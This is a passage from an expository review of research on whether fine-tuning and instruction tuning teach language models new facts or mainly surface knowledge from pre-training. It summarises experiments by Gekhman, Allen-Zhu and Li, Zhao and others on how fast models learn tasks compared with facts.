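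Even good examples of general responses turned out to be unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on one narrow task at a time and then gave it ordinary requests. Its win rate was 23.7% after training on school mathematics problems, 22.9% after poems and 16.9% after short Python programs. The model trained on poems answered in prose when asked how US states got their names. The exception was the model trained on records of chess games, which responded to almost everything with chess moves and won 2.1% of the time.

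Finally, they replaced training with three hand-written rules that adjust the base model's probabilities. One makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third raises or lowers the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won only 24.4% of comparisons, but the rules contain no information about any subject, so all the content of its responses came from pre-training.

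Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they put examples in the prompt. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.94 with three answers without their questions, almost the same as with complete pairs (6.99). Three questions without answers lowered its score from 6.52 to 5.90.

Quite different tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with FLAN, which did much worse on held-out tasks when its tuning data had no instructions. FLAN had to give short answers in the form each task required, and bare inputs and outputs from dozens of datasets don't teach a model to look for that form in an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues tested open-ended requests, where the required form is nearly always a few helpful paragraphs.

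### Counting the bits that tuning has to supply

All this evidence supports the same view, but "superficial" has no agreed meaning. A thousand examples, a small adapter and a short prompt are each small in a different sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared them by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length in bits.

Take a task T and a target score δ, such as 90% on school arithmetic. The complexity of the task at that score is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

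C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

The program P has to be self-contained. For arithmetic problems written in English it would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret the language as well as do the sums. Now let the program use a model with weights θ without counting the weights towards its length. The shortest program of this kind gives the conditional complexity:

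C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

The difference between the two numbers is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many useful tasks, the first number is high and the second is low.

No algorithm can compute either number in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs and measured those. They used three kinds:

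- **Data:** The program contains training examples in compressed form. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions.
- **Adapters:** The program contains the trained values of LoRA matrices and attaches them to the model.
- **Prompts:** The program contains a compressed prompt and places it before each test question.

The scheme uses the model itself to compress the data and the prompts. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the training loss on that token measured in bits. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds almost nothing to the length of a program.

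The programs can be very short. Before adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Most of those bits are probably code, since most of the shortest programs were prompt-based and the Python script for a prompt-based program takes 3,704 bits by itself. If this program was prompt-based, its prompt used only about 650 bits. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

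Higher scores required larger programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs barely improved on that. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow rules such as "do not use commas", the models needed programs of a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores. Fine-tuning on a few examples worked best at medium program sizes, and adapters worked best at the largest.

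Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The best program got Olmo 3 7B to 1.1% on GSM8K from random weights and to 67.6% from the pre-trained weights, though the higher score took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference, because the model was already close to its best score. Post-training also raised the best score. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, and gains that large are hard to describe as only better access to what pre-training stored.

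Every measured length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist, and some of the bounds look very loose. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a full copy of its 3 billion weights. The training data would fit in about 30 million bits, so in principle a program could store the data, repeat the training and get the same weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also couldn't estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they couldn't measure how much information the models contain.

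The comparison of checkpoints is also complicated by the post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, which in both cases included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop in program length, and they added a translation task and an inference task to separate the effects. The pre-trained checkpoints also seem to come from before mid-training, so some of the effect attributed to post-training probably comes from mid-training.

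### Wrong answers the model already gave, and right answers it did not know

None of this evidence involves deliberately teaching new facts. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two things a training pair can teach: how to respond and the facts in the response. They used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and four base models (Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2).

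They first put each question to the base model after five solved examples, and counted its answer as the model's own if it had a probability above 0.5. They then built three training sets of equal size for each model and subject:

- **Harmonious:** questions that the base model had answered correctly, with the correct answers.
- **Incompatible:** questions that it had answered wrongly, with the correct answers.
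- **Self-aligning:** the same questions as in the incompatible set, but with the base model's own wrong answers.

Each set had about 500 to 2,500 questions, with an explanation for every answer. Ren and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data. They tested the tuned models on new questions from the same dataset, on MMLU exam questions in the same subject, and on MMLU questions in other subjects.

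Models trained on the self-aligning set, where every answer is wrong, beat those trained on the incompatible set in 45 of 48 comparisons. Their average advantage was 5.25 points on the same dataset, 9.78 on the same subject in MMLU and 6.97 on other subjects. Models trained on the harmonious set did best, beating those trained on the incompatible set by 11 to 15 points on average. If the training had helped because of the facts it contained, the incompatible set should have been the most useful and the self-aligning set should have been harmful. The table gives some of the scores, including the three comparisons that the self-aligning set did not win.

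| Model, subject and test | Harmonious | Incompatible | Self-aligning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, history, same dataset | 46.80 | 33.20 | 40.80 |
| Mistral 7B, history, MMLU history | 67.74 | 29.35 | 50.11 |
| Mistral 7B, history, other MMLU subjects | 53.07 | 32.98 | 45.07 |
| Llama 2 70B, medicine, MMLU medicine | 65.37 | 61.40 | 63.11 |
| Exception: Llama 2 7B, engineering, MMLU engineering | 42.07 | 31.03 | 26.21 |
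| Exception: Llama 2 7B, law, same dataset | 37.60 | 34.00 | 33.20 |
| Exception: Llama 2 13B, medicine, same dataset | 40.83 | 36.05 | 34.41 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the cleanest because the questions are identical, whereas the harmonious set contains easier questions, which could affect the results. Even this comparison is flawed, because the base model wrote the explanations for its own wrong answers, while the explanations for the correct ones came from GPT-3.5 or the medical dataset. The self-aligning text was therefore closer to what the model would have written anyway.

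In a further test, Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short piece of evidence for each question in the incompatible set and added it to the instruction. The model could then learn to answer by reading the fact instead of recalling it. Average scores rose by 8.2 points for Llama 2 7B, 9.5 for Llama 2 13B and 4.0 for Mistral 7B, even though the test questions came without evidence. Only Mistral's score on the same dataset fell, from 38.77 to 37.22.

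Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning works by aligning instructions with knowledge the model already has, and that trying to add facts does little good and may do harm. The second conclusion needs some care because all the test questions were new, so the scores don't show whether the models learned the facts they trained on. They measure how teaching those facts affected the models' performance on other questions.

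The harm may also arise because the correct answer in the incompatible set is never the model's first choice. Training on this set could teach the model to avoid its first choice in general, which would hurt it on every question it used to get right. That would explain why training on history questions left Mistral close to guessing on MMLU history and also hurt it in other subjects. It would also fit the results with added evidence, because a model given the relevant fact is unlikely to favor a wrong answer.

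Mixing the incompatible and self-aligning sets often worked better than using either alone, so agreement with the model's own answers doesn't fully explain the results. Ren and colleagues propose that performance depends on how close the tuned model's answers stay to those of the base model. Across their Mistral models, closeness was associated with higher scores (a correlation of about 0.8), but for Llama 2 7B the correlation was weak and could have been chance. In both smaller Llama models, the self-aligning set moved the answer probabilities further from the base model than the incompatible set did, but usually gave better scores.

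### What stays the same inside the model

If tuning mostly surfaces stored knowledge, the facts should stay where pre-training put them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this with pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its internal states. They then ran it on the false one, swapping in one saved state at a time, and recorded which swaps pushed its answer towards "true". Those swaps show where the model handles that fact.

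The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements, one of which came from the fine-tuning data. Internal states from the base model also worked when Du and colleagues put them into the tuned model. The reverse often failed, so tuning had also developed some new representations. The statements were simple, and the base model could probably judge them already, so the test can show that old facts stay in place but not whether tuning can add new ones.

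*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found a similar pattern when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored. In three model families, largely the same attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) resolved the conflict before and after tuning, but tuning changed their influence a lot. By the paper's measure of reliance on context, base models followed a brief false statement in the prompt 65% to 87% of the time, and tuned models 22% to 37% of the time.

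Tuning can also change whether a model uses information it clearly has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions. The classifiers distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements contained a "not". Several base models still answered questions about such statements badly, and tuning fixed their answers.

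Tuning made the answers worse on average for a different question, whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although the internal states still separated the two kinds of text well. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, except that the changes weren't confined to the network's last layers. Where Laubrock could trace them, they began in the early or middle layers.

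### Why surfacing would help tasks more than facts

These results suggest why instruction tuning improves performance on new tasks more than it adds facts. Most requests call for the same manner of answering, which any set of varied examples can teach. Once the model has learned it, every ability from pre-training that depended on the right form of answer becomes easier to use. That is why tuning on translation can help with arithmetic. But practice at answering won't teach the model that Benedict is in Hubbard County if its weights don't already contain that fact.

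Program length gives a rough measure of the difference. In the earlier illustration, the base model gave Hubbard County a 1 in 10,000 chance among short place names, so supplying that answer takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. A thousand unrelated facts of the same kind would take about 13,000 bits, three times the length of the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The same program works for any number of arithmetic problems, while each additional fact of this kind needs about 13 more bits.

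On this view, tuning also couldn't surface a skill that pre-training never stored, such as translating a language that never appeared in the pre-training data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and argues more broadly that no post-training method can draw out a capability that pre-training didn't supply.

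If instruction tuning only surfaces skills and facts that pre-training stored, part of the gap between them comes from how researchers choose what to test. Pre-training has usually covered a held-out task or something close to it, but researchers label a fact Unknown only after the base model has repeatedly failed to produce it. The usual comparison is therefore between tasks the model can probably already do and facts it probably doesn't have, and surfacing can help only with the tasks.

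Surfacing should therefore improve factual scores too, as long as the facts are already stored, and there seems to be plenty of room for improvement. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. A fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

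GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. These models had already been through post-training, so it had evidently left many stored facts hard to recall. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pre-training, so the share stored would presumably be much lower for obscure or private information.

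However, surfacing can't explain the whole gap. When the training data include the Benedict pair itself, the response supplies the missing information, and nothing about surfacing would stop the model from storing it. If the model still learns such facts poorly, the cause must be how training fits them. Experiments that track known and unknown facts during fine-tuning find that models fit the unknown ones more slowly.

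## The view that facts are harder to learn than tasks

The examples in a tuning set usually share a way of responding but state different facts. Every example therefore gives the model more practice at responding that way, while only the few that state a particular fact can teach that fact. On this view, fine-tuning can add new facts, but the model learns them much later than it learns the task.

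### Why examples teach the format faster than the facts

Suppose a tuning set has 10,000 question-answer pairs, each with a short answer that states a different fact, and the model goes through the set three times. It practises the answer format 30,000 times but sees each fact only three times. If the questions are spread evenly over 12 relations, such as "Where is … located?", it gets 2,500 chances to learn what kind of answer each relation needs.

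The way training changes the weights widens this difference. Each training step uses a batch of examples and averages their gradients (a gradient is the change in the weights that would lower an example's loss fastest). With batches of 128 examples, three passes take about 234 steps. As with the Benedict pair earlier, we can split each example's gradient into a part for manner, mᵢ, and a part for the fact, fᵢ. The average gradient for one batch is then

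g = (1/128) Σ mᵢ + (1/128) Σ fᵢ

The manner parts point in roughly the same direction, so their average is about as large as any one of them. The fact parts point in mostly unrelated directions, so each fact gets about 1/128 of the update it would get alone, and only in three of the 234 steps. The other 231 steps may not affect it, or may partly undo what the model has learned.

The same reasoning applies to tasks that involve more than a format. Ten thousand addition problems all train the same procedure, even though their answers differ, while ten thousand questions about people's birthplaces have no procedure in common.

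This argument is mainly about the order in which a model learns the manner of answering and the facts. Once the model has learned the manner of answering, that part of the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the facts, so further passes over the data should teach them. LIMA's results suggest that about a thousand examples can be enough to teach the manner of answering, which would leave most of a long training run for the facts.

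### How quickly a model fits known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues found this difference in speed while studying whether fine-tuning on new facts makes a model give more wrong answers about facts it already knows. They sorted the facts with SliCK, then made several training sets of 6,142 questions each for the PaLM 2-S base model. The share of Unknown facts varied between sets, but all had the same mix of 12 relations. They trained all the model's weights for 50 passes, in batches of 128, and checked accuracy on a separate development set after every pass.

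Accuracy on the development set usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes. By then the model could answer most of the Known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it answered every training question correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also tried learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower, and their conclusions held.

Known and Unknown questions have the same format, so the difference in speed must come from the facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the experiment the same way. It repeats the setup with only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. It uses accuracy on HighlyKnown facts to measure how well the model has learned the task, and accuracy on Unknown facts to measure how many new facts it has learned.

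Two other results from Gekhman and colleagues fit the argument about shared updates. They trained one copy of the model only on Unknown facts and stopped at its best development score, when it had fitted few of them. It still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 98.7% for a copy trained on HighlyKnown facts. So the model had learned how to answer questions from these examples without learning most of the facts in them.

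In the other experiment, half of the training facts were Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know", so thousands of examples had the same response. By the early-stopping point, the model declined to answer 41.3% of the test questions and answered 61.8% of the rest correctly. It had learned the shared response, and to some extent when to use it, in a period when models usually learn few of the individual answers.

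However, the model answered only about 36% of all the test questions correctly, compared with 43.0% when it had trained on the real answers, so it must have declined some questions it could have answered.

### What happens when the model fits the unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether Unknown examples were harmful or just unhelpful by removing them from each training set and training again on the remaining Known examples. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to test accuracy, probably because the model had not yet fitted most of the Unknown examples.

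After 50 passes, models trained with Unknown examples did worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Long training on Known examples alone did little harm, so the number of passes can't explain the drop by itself. The table shows test accuracy for models trained on a single category of facts and for one trained on the dataset's natural mix.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
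|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The model trained on Unknown facts lost about 40 points on questions the base model had always answered correctly. Researchers disagree about why learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones, but the damage limits how well longer training can solve the problem.

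Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear model, which they fitted to results from every training set after every pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6 if the model fits all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4 if it fits all of both. The measured scores were 43.0 at early stopping and 38.8 after 50 passes. The formula is therefore 2.4 points too low both times, but the predicted and measured drops are both about 4.2 points.

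The linear model explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy. On seven relations absent from the training data, the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs. Therefore, a model that learned answers it didn't know to "Where is … located?" could become worse at answering "Who founded …?".

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and one format of short questions, with no other kinds of instruction data. Still, their results suggest that ordinary instruction tuning stops before it teaches many new facts. Hugging Face made four passes through its fine-tuning data for SmolLM3, fewer than PaLM 2-S needed to reach its best development score.

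### How many exposures a fact needs in pre-training

Pre-training can present the same fact hundreds or thousands of times in different wordings. To measure how much this matters, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024). The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the biographies covered 10,000 to 10 million people. Every fact was random, so the models couldn't work it out from general knowledge.

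They counted an exposure each time a fact appeared in training, so one pass through a large web collection might include a million exposures to the capital of the United States. In their main dataset, the program that wrote the biographies chose from about 50 sentence templates for each detail and shuffled the sentences, so the wording of a person's biography almost never repeated.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured what a model had stored in bits. A person's details, including birth date, university and employer, carry about 47.6 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible combinations. A model that gives the correct details a probability of 1 has stored all 47.6 bits. Otherwise, its loss on those details, also in bits, is subtracted:

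bits stored per person ≈ 47.6 − loss on the person's details

The full measure also counts the information needed to store the names. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio.

With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The 2-bit figure held across a wide range of model shapes and datasets, but at 100 exposures, models with the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored up to 1.3 times less than those with the GPT-2 design.

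At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Ten thousand facts at 13 bits each would take up less than a thousandth of one percent of that capacity. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to explain why fine-tuning adds so few facts, unless pre-training has filled the model almost completely.

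Comparing three presentations in fine-tuning with 100 or 1,000 exposures exaggerates the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch and measured how many exposures the models needed to reach their storage capacity. PaLM 2-S, which had already learned language and a great deal of knowledge, learned to answer all its Unknown training questions within 50 presentations of each, so learning a fact doesn't require a thousand exposures.

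A model can need more exposures to learn a fact when the training data also contains other material. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed each token of useful biography with seven tokens of junk. After 100 exposures, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge than without the junk. The loss was 3-fold at 300 exposures and 1.3-fold at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, because the models learned which text was worth storing. A rare fact in a large, mixed instruction dataset may be similarly hard to learn, although the experiment tested only pre-training.

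### The stages of learning a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track what a model learns throughout training. Their main model had 44 million parameters. For each person, they reserved some sentence templates for testing, so the model had to recall facts in wording it hadn't seen used for that person.

They compared the model's loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew how common each answer was but nothing about any individual. For 200 equally common universities, such a model would give each one a probability of 1 in 200. Learning went through three phases:

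1. The model quickly learned the general pattern of answers, such as which words are universities, and reached the baseline.
2. Its loss stayed at the baseline for a long time. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. It began to connect individual people with their details, and its accuracy gradually rose.

The shared-update argument predicts this order. Every biography follows the general pattern, so the model learns it first. When there are more people, each one appears less often, and the model takes longer to learn the individual facts. The phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even in a network without attention.

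The need for repetition only partly explains the plateau. During it, the model also develops attention patterns that let it use a person's name from earlier in the text when it predicts a detail about them. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but gave it attention patterns from a model that had finished the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Learning facts therefore depends partly on a skill that applies across facts. Training on a small group of people first, and then on everyone, also helped the model store more, presumably because it could learn the skill sooner from people it saw often.

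A pre-trained model already has this skill, so the lack of it can't explain why fine-tuning is slow to teach new facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its attention patterns hardly changed. Even so, in the first few hundred steps the model learned very little about the new people and lost much of what it knew about the old ones. It started to learn the new facts only with longer training.

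Some researchers suggest that overconfidence is part of the reason fine-tuning struggles to add new facts. As soon as a model learns facts about some people, it also starts to give confident wrong answers about people it has never seen. Suppose it is asked where one of these people studied, and it gives a 90% probability to the wrong university and divides the rest equally among the other 199. The correct university then has a probability of about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 200 if the model had guessed evenly. Fine-tuning has to undo this false confidence as well as teach the fact.

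The models in these experiments are very small and were trained only on text about invented people, so the length of each phase won't be the same in a commercial model. The results are better evidence for the order of learning than for its speed.

### Examples that fine-tuning leaves unlearned

Real fine-tuning datasets mix facts, skills and errors. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this material Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo 2 models learn, using ten datasets. After the training loss had settled, they turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option, and asked the model five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model was right less than 20% of the time, meaning it got all five tries wrong.

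On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned. Xue and colleagues then ran a series of checks to assign a cause to each failure.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The base model lacks knowledge that the example depends on | 18.7% |
| The example contradicts something the base model learned in pre-training | 13.2% |
| Training examples contradict one another | 14.1% |
| Later training overwrites what the model learned from earlier examples | 17.4% |
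| The model has trained too little on rare or complex patterns | 14.6% |

The shares add up to only 78%, and Xue and colleagues don't account for the rest. The checks run in a fixed order, so an example with two problems may count only towards the first. The shares are therefore uncertain, but the list shows that slow learning is only one reason for failure. More training passes might help with rare patterns, but they won't resolve a contradiction between two training examples.

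The 15.3% figure probably also leaves out many facts that the models hadn't learned. A model that guessed independently among four options on each try would get at least one of five tries right about 76% of the time, and the example would then not count as unlearned. The test is better at finding questions that a model consistently gets wrong.

Xue and colleagues also tested whether more passes could fill gaps in the base model's knowledge. They compared this with continued pre-training on a mix of 80% general text and 20% background documents about the missing topics, followed by the usual fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of these gaps each method filled.

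| Dataset | Fine-tuning, 2 passes | Fine-tuning, 10 passes | Continued pre-training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 65.3 | 66.8 | 82.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 62.5 | 63.8 | 80.5 |
| TechFAQ (technology) | 68.1 | 69.5 | 83.6 |
| FinanceBench (finance) | 63.8 | 65.4 | 81.7 |

Eight extra passes added less than two points on any dataset, and Xue and colleagues conclude that longer fine-tuning can't fill the gaps. Their result is compatible with PaLM 2-S answering every training question after 50 passes, because they stopped at ten. PaLM 2-S had also fitted few of its Unknown facts after 5 to 10 passes.

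The two tests also measure different abilities. Xue and colleagues asked models to recognise the right answer among several options, while Gekhman and colleagues asked them to produce the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that recognition and recall emerge at different points in training, so multiple-choice and written-answer tests may give different estimates of how fast a model learns.

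The gain from continued pre-training was much larger, but that doesn't show that its training loss is better for teaching facts. The background corpus had about 20 documents for each missing topic, so the models also got more information, in more forms. Continued pre-training also lowered OLMo 2 7B's scores on all six general benchmarks that Xue and colleagues ran, by between 1.2% and 8.1%.

### Why slow learning isn't the whole explanation

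If new facts were only slow to learn, a model should be able to use them after enough training. Gekhman and colleagues showed that a model does fit unknown facts after enough passes over the training data. But they measured this with the exact questions from training, and their test questions were about other subjects, so their results don't show whether the model could use the new facts in any other way.

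Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this directly in an earlier experiment in the biography series, reported in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had already been trained on everyone's biography, and fine-tuning had taught them how to answer questions, so they only had to apply that skill to the remaining biographies.

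When each person had a single biography in fixed wording, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy. Yet it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the person's name in the biographies. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed after 1,350 exposures to each person, and no fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried fixed the problem.

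A lack of storage didn't cause the failure either. In their later capacity experiments, models trained on one fixed biography per person still stored almost 2 bits per parameter. The models had the information, but mostly in a form they could retrieve only when prompted with the original wording.

Varying the biographies mattered much more than adding exposures. With five versions of each biography, using different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Five versions with different wordings but a fixed sentence order gave 41%, and five copies of the same sentences in shuffled order gave 70%. Varying only some people's biographies also improved the model's answers about the others, so part of the benefit comes from learning a better way to store facts in general.

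Allen-Zhu and Li also got good results without varying the text. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even though each person had only one biography. The training data contained no questions about those people, so the benefit came from training the model on questions while it was still learning the biographies. Developers who add instruction data before fine-tuning, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, may get some of the same benefit.

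*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) finds a similar separation when models learn new facts in fine-tuning. After identical training on the same facts, some models could retrieve them when asked in other forms and others couldn't, depending on which forms of request they had practised beforehand. Each model saw the facts the same number of times, so the speed of learning can't explain the difference. The experiments used controlled data, and the results may differ for facts in natural text.

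## The view that the gap comes from the amount, form and testing of the material

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when the question takes an unfamiliar form. Part of the gap between tasks and facts may therefore come from how researchers teach and test each. They usually teach a task with examples that look just like the test, but they often teach facts with articles, hundreds of facts at a time, and then test them with questions. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) argue in *From Style to Facts* that such differences explain the gap. They call the usual division between customising a model for a task and giving it new knowledge "a distinction without a difference".

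### From British English to a World Cup result

Zhao and colleagues begin with a series of increasingly specific things a developer might want to teach a model. The first is to write in British English, which is much the same as writing as if one were British. The second is to act like an athlete competing for England at a World Cup. The third is to act as if England had won the 2025 World Cup, and a model that does this consistently has more or less learned that England won. The series starts with a style and ends with a fact, and it's hard to say where one becomes the other.

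This doesn't prove that styles and facts are alike, because small steps can connect very different things. But if fine-tuning works well at one end of the series and badly at the other, something measurable ought to change along the way.

### Ten tones and 259 articles

They first measured the two ends with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For style, they had a language model rewrite chatbot replies in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. They tuned a separate copy of Gemini for each tone, making 40 passes through 500 to 700 exchanges. The ten copies then replied to the same new prompts, and another model matched 96.3% of the replies to the correct tone.

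To test whether Gemini could learn new facts, they tuned it, again for 40 passes, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its training data ended. They then asked questions such as what heat index Iba, in the Philippines, recorded on April 28, 2024 (53 °C). The tuned models got 11% right.

The tone and fact scores aren't on the same scale. Zhao and colleagues put the score for random matching at 30%, but randomly matching ten replies to ten tones gets one right on average, or 10%. A random guess at a heat index would do much worse. The training also differed in several ways. Every exchange in the sarcastic set demonstrates sarcasm, while a particular temperature may appear only once in an article. The tone models were trained on the same kind of exchange they were tested on, while the fact models were trained on articles and tested with questions, as in the current-events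 test of Ovadia and colleagues.

### Varying one thing at a time

To separate these differences, Zhao and colleagues built a large grid of experiments.

| What varied | Options |
|---|---|
| Amount | 20 facts about one subject, 200 about ten subjects, or 4,000 about 200 subjects |
| Content | numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | a real entity, a fictional one, or a persona for the model to adopt |
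| Training format | question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play as the subject, Wikipedia-style articles, or reasoning problems that use the fact along the way |
| Test | direct questions, conversational questions, role-play questions, filling a blank in an article, finishing a cut-off article, or reasoning problems |

They tuned nearly 700 models, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Flash, and gave each one all six tests.

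The facts were invented, even those about real subjects. Zhao and colleagues chose subjects with very short Wikipedia entries, so that an invented detail was unlikely to contradict anything Gemini had already learned. They wrote the facts in incompatible pairs and picked one from each pair at random. For example, a football referee had shown either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. In a categorical pair, a fossil is found near either one kind of shellfish or a trilobite. In an emotional pair, a baker feels either satisfaction or exhilaration when her dough rises.

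Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. Zhao and colleagues also kept only test questions that a model could answer correctly on all five attempts when given the facts in its prompt. A wrong answer from a tuned model should therefore mean that it failed to recall the fact.

### Question-answer pairs and articles

Models generally did best when the test resembled their training format, except when they were trained on articles. Gemini learned more from question-answer pairs than from articles, even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article or finish one. Training on articles led to fairly low scores on all the tests, especially direct questions. Training on question-answer pairs led to scores at or near the top on everything except reasoning problems. Pro and Flash showed the same pattern.

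Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some direct test questions may have closely resembled training questions. But the question-answer models also did well on conversational and role-play questions, which were worded differently.

The articles probably didn't lack information. A 20-fact dataset contained about 777 question-answer pairs or about 100 articles, so each fact appeared roughly 39 times in the pairs. A sample two-paragraph article about a mountain shrub contains about 15 numerical details. If that article is typical and most of its details are among the 20 facts, each fact appeared about 75 times in the articles.

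Zhao and colleagues suspect a "random access" problem, in which a model can recite a document in order but can't jump to a detail in the middle. Allen-Zhu and Li saw something similar with fixed biographies. The loss may also contribute, because a fact makes up much of the text it covers in a short answer, while in the shrub article it also covers details such as rugged terrain and dry, rocky slopes. The sample article is a response to a request, so this could matter for ordinary instruction tuning, where facts often appear in long answers.

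Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage with other models in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*. They trained LoRA adapters on 15 recent research papers and had a language model grade the answers to questions about them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.187 after training on the original text and 5.893 after training on question-answer pairs that GPT-4.1 wrote from it. Qwen3 8B went from 4.587 to 5.409. The question-answer sets were about 50% longer than the original text, which may account for a little of the gain.

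In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 40 stories and patient records, then asked questions about each document without showing it to the model. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. Adapters trained on question-answer pairs scored about 0.19 to 0.26, while those trained on the documents with next-token prediction scored close to the untrained model.

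They also tried putting the source passage in the prompt next to each training question. Scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.13, even though the questions and answers were still there. The model could lower its loss by taking the answer from the passage, so training put little pressure on it to store anything.

The same mechanism may explain a result in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, which compares fine-tuning tasks built from the same facts. Models retained 48% of the facts after tasks such as answering questions and filling in blanks, compared with 17% after translation and 20% after converting text to JSON, a structured data format. In translation, the source text already contains the fact, so a model that can translate already gives the correct response a high probability, and learning the fact would barely reduce the loss.

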